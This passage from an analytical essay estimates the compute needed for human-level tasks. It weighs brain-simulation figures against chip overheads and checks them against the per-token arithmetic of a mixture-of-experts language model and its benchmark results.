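| 400,000 | Simulating a 6502 program at switch level | 2.5 × 10^9 |

The last row is hard to believe because it gives the whole brain a quarter of the compute that EfficientNet-B2 uses to classify ten images per second. A better classifier might need less, but it would be strange if vision, speech, planning and movement together needed so little compute.

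The main problem with the larger factors is that they compare simulating transistors with performing a task, and nobody knows where simulating spikes falls between the two. A count of spikes may be mostly overhead if a spike resembles one transistor switching, but it is already close to the useful arithmetic if a spike resembles one of the H100's multiplications. Estimates based on spikes also already leave out ion channels, proteins and voltages along the dendrites, which take up most of the compute in a detailed simulation, so applying the full discount for transistors would remove some of the same detail twice.

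Carlsmith applied one of his methods for estimating the brain's compute to a V100 GPU. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per clock tick, he got 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's real speed. He took this as a sign that his brain estimates could be far too high. But he saw no way to correct the V100 figure without knowing how the chip works, and for the same reason he didn't divide his brain estimate by 200,000.

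Neuroscience offers better grounds for some discount, though not a number, because the brain seems to do work that a silicon machine might skip. Neurons are noisy, and the neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of them to represent the same variable, probably because a single neuron can't do so reliably. A digital chip can store the variable once. Carlsmith also cites a finding that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can vary in only about ten independent ways. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, mainly compensates for how slowly signals travel along nerve fibres. If he is right, an AI on fast chips could do without much of it.

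Other differences increase the compute a chip needs to do the brain's work. If neurons use physical effects to do useful arithmetic, as the ideal resistor grid does, a program has to do that arithmetic too, so the simulation has less overhead to remove.

### When the model is too coarse

Discounting a model's compute to estimate what a task requires makes sense only if the model would work. Gate-level simulations of Thompson's evolved circuit took 60 billion operations per second and never distinguished the two tones, so dividing that figure by any discount would not show how much compute the task requires.

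Larson's roundworm is a biological example. A very simple neural network can make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but it has to be retrained to crawl backwards. Even then, nobody knows whether it would reverse as often as a real worm does, or for the same reasons. Most of the worm's neurons signal to each other through synapses without firing spikes, so counting spikes would give a compute estimate near zero for an animal that finds food and escapes danger.

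An observer would make the same mistake with a chip by allowing one operation for each byte that NVIDIA's Rubin fetches from memory, which would give about 1/2,300 of the chip's rated speed. Allowing one FLOP per arriving spike similarly leaves almost nothing for what happens inside the neuron. The event-driven substitute for the layer 5 cell uses about 300 FLOP for each spike it receives. If all that behaviour matters to the brain's tasks, the one-FLOP count is a few hundred times too low for such cells, which would more than cancel Byrnes's discount.

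The more detailed the brain simulation, the more likely it is to use more compute than the task requires, and the less likely it is to use too little. A model of ion currents throughout the brain, at 10^22 FLOP/s, probably includes most of what matters, so that much compute is plausibly enough and very likely far more than a well-designed machine would use. Estimates based on counting spikes, at 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, are closer to what such a machine might use but more likely to leave something out.

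### A check that needs no neuroscience

A language model performs some human tasks without simulating neurons, and we can calculate how much arithmetic it does. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights (learned numbers) of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to the Chinese news article *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

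It can do this because it is a *mixture of experts*, a model with many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the computation depends on the active parameters, while the memory has to hold all the parameters.

Each active parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition, so one token takes 2 × 104 billion, or about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP. A person who reads 250 words per minute gets through about 5.4 tokens per second, assuming 1.3 tokens per word. Producing text at that speed takes:

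2.1 × 10^11 × 5.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The model also compares each new token with the text before it, a step called *attention*. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) gives the standard count for this step as 2 × T × d multiply-and-add pairs per layer, where T is the length of the text in tokens and d is how many numbers represent each token. The next table uses guesses of 100 layers and a d of 8,000.

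| Earlier text | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.4 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| 100,000 tokens | 5.3 × 10^11 | 2.9 × 10^12 |
| 1 million tokens, its limit | 3.4 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^13 |

The estimates in the bottom rows are probably too high, because Moonshot AI replaced some of the attention layers with ones that skip part of the comparison. But models like this one often write long reasoning before they answer. If the model wrote ten tokens for every one that a person read, a short exchange would take about 10^13 FLOP/s.

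All these figures are below Carlsmith's 10^15, and the simplest is about two billion times smaller than the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s from scaling the mouse cortex simulation up to a human brain. An RTX 4090 could do the arithmetic for the first row at under 2% of its rated speed. But it couldn't hold the model, whose weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. That is 14 times the 100 gigabytes that Byrnes allows for everything a person remembers.

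The model does a good deal of skilled work for this amount of arithmetic. According to Kimi's announcement, the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming and system tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. In one internal test, Kimi's model built a simulation of a human body and improved the walking controller over 167 rounds, until the figure walked for 11.2 seconds instead of collapsing almost at once. According to 问舟, the model ranked first among open-weight models and 13th among all models on Agent Arena, which measures how well models do in users' real sessions.

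So 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for the tasks that the model can do, and those tasks don't require as much compute as a brain simulation. Byrnes made a similar comparison in 2023 with GPT-3, a much older model. Assuming that the whole cortex uses 10^14 FLOP/s, he estimated that GPT-3 did about ten times as much "thinking per FLOP" as the tenth of the cortex that he thought did comparable work.

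The check covers only part of what people do. Kimi K3.1 Pro fails about a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks. It takes in text and images and produces only text, so its score isn't evidence of the compute needed for surgery or calligraphy. Its weights also stay fixed while it works, whereas a person keeps learning, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train it. If Christiano is right, a single task on which the brain is nearly as efficient as possible would keep the minimum compute for all human tasks high, and the model may be unable to do that task. The model's failures don't show that the tasks it fails need more FLOP/s, though, because a model can also fail for lack of the right training.
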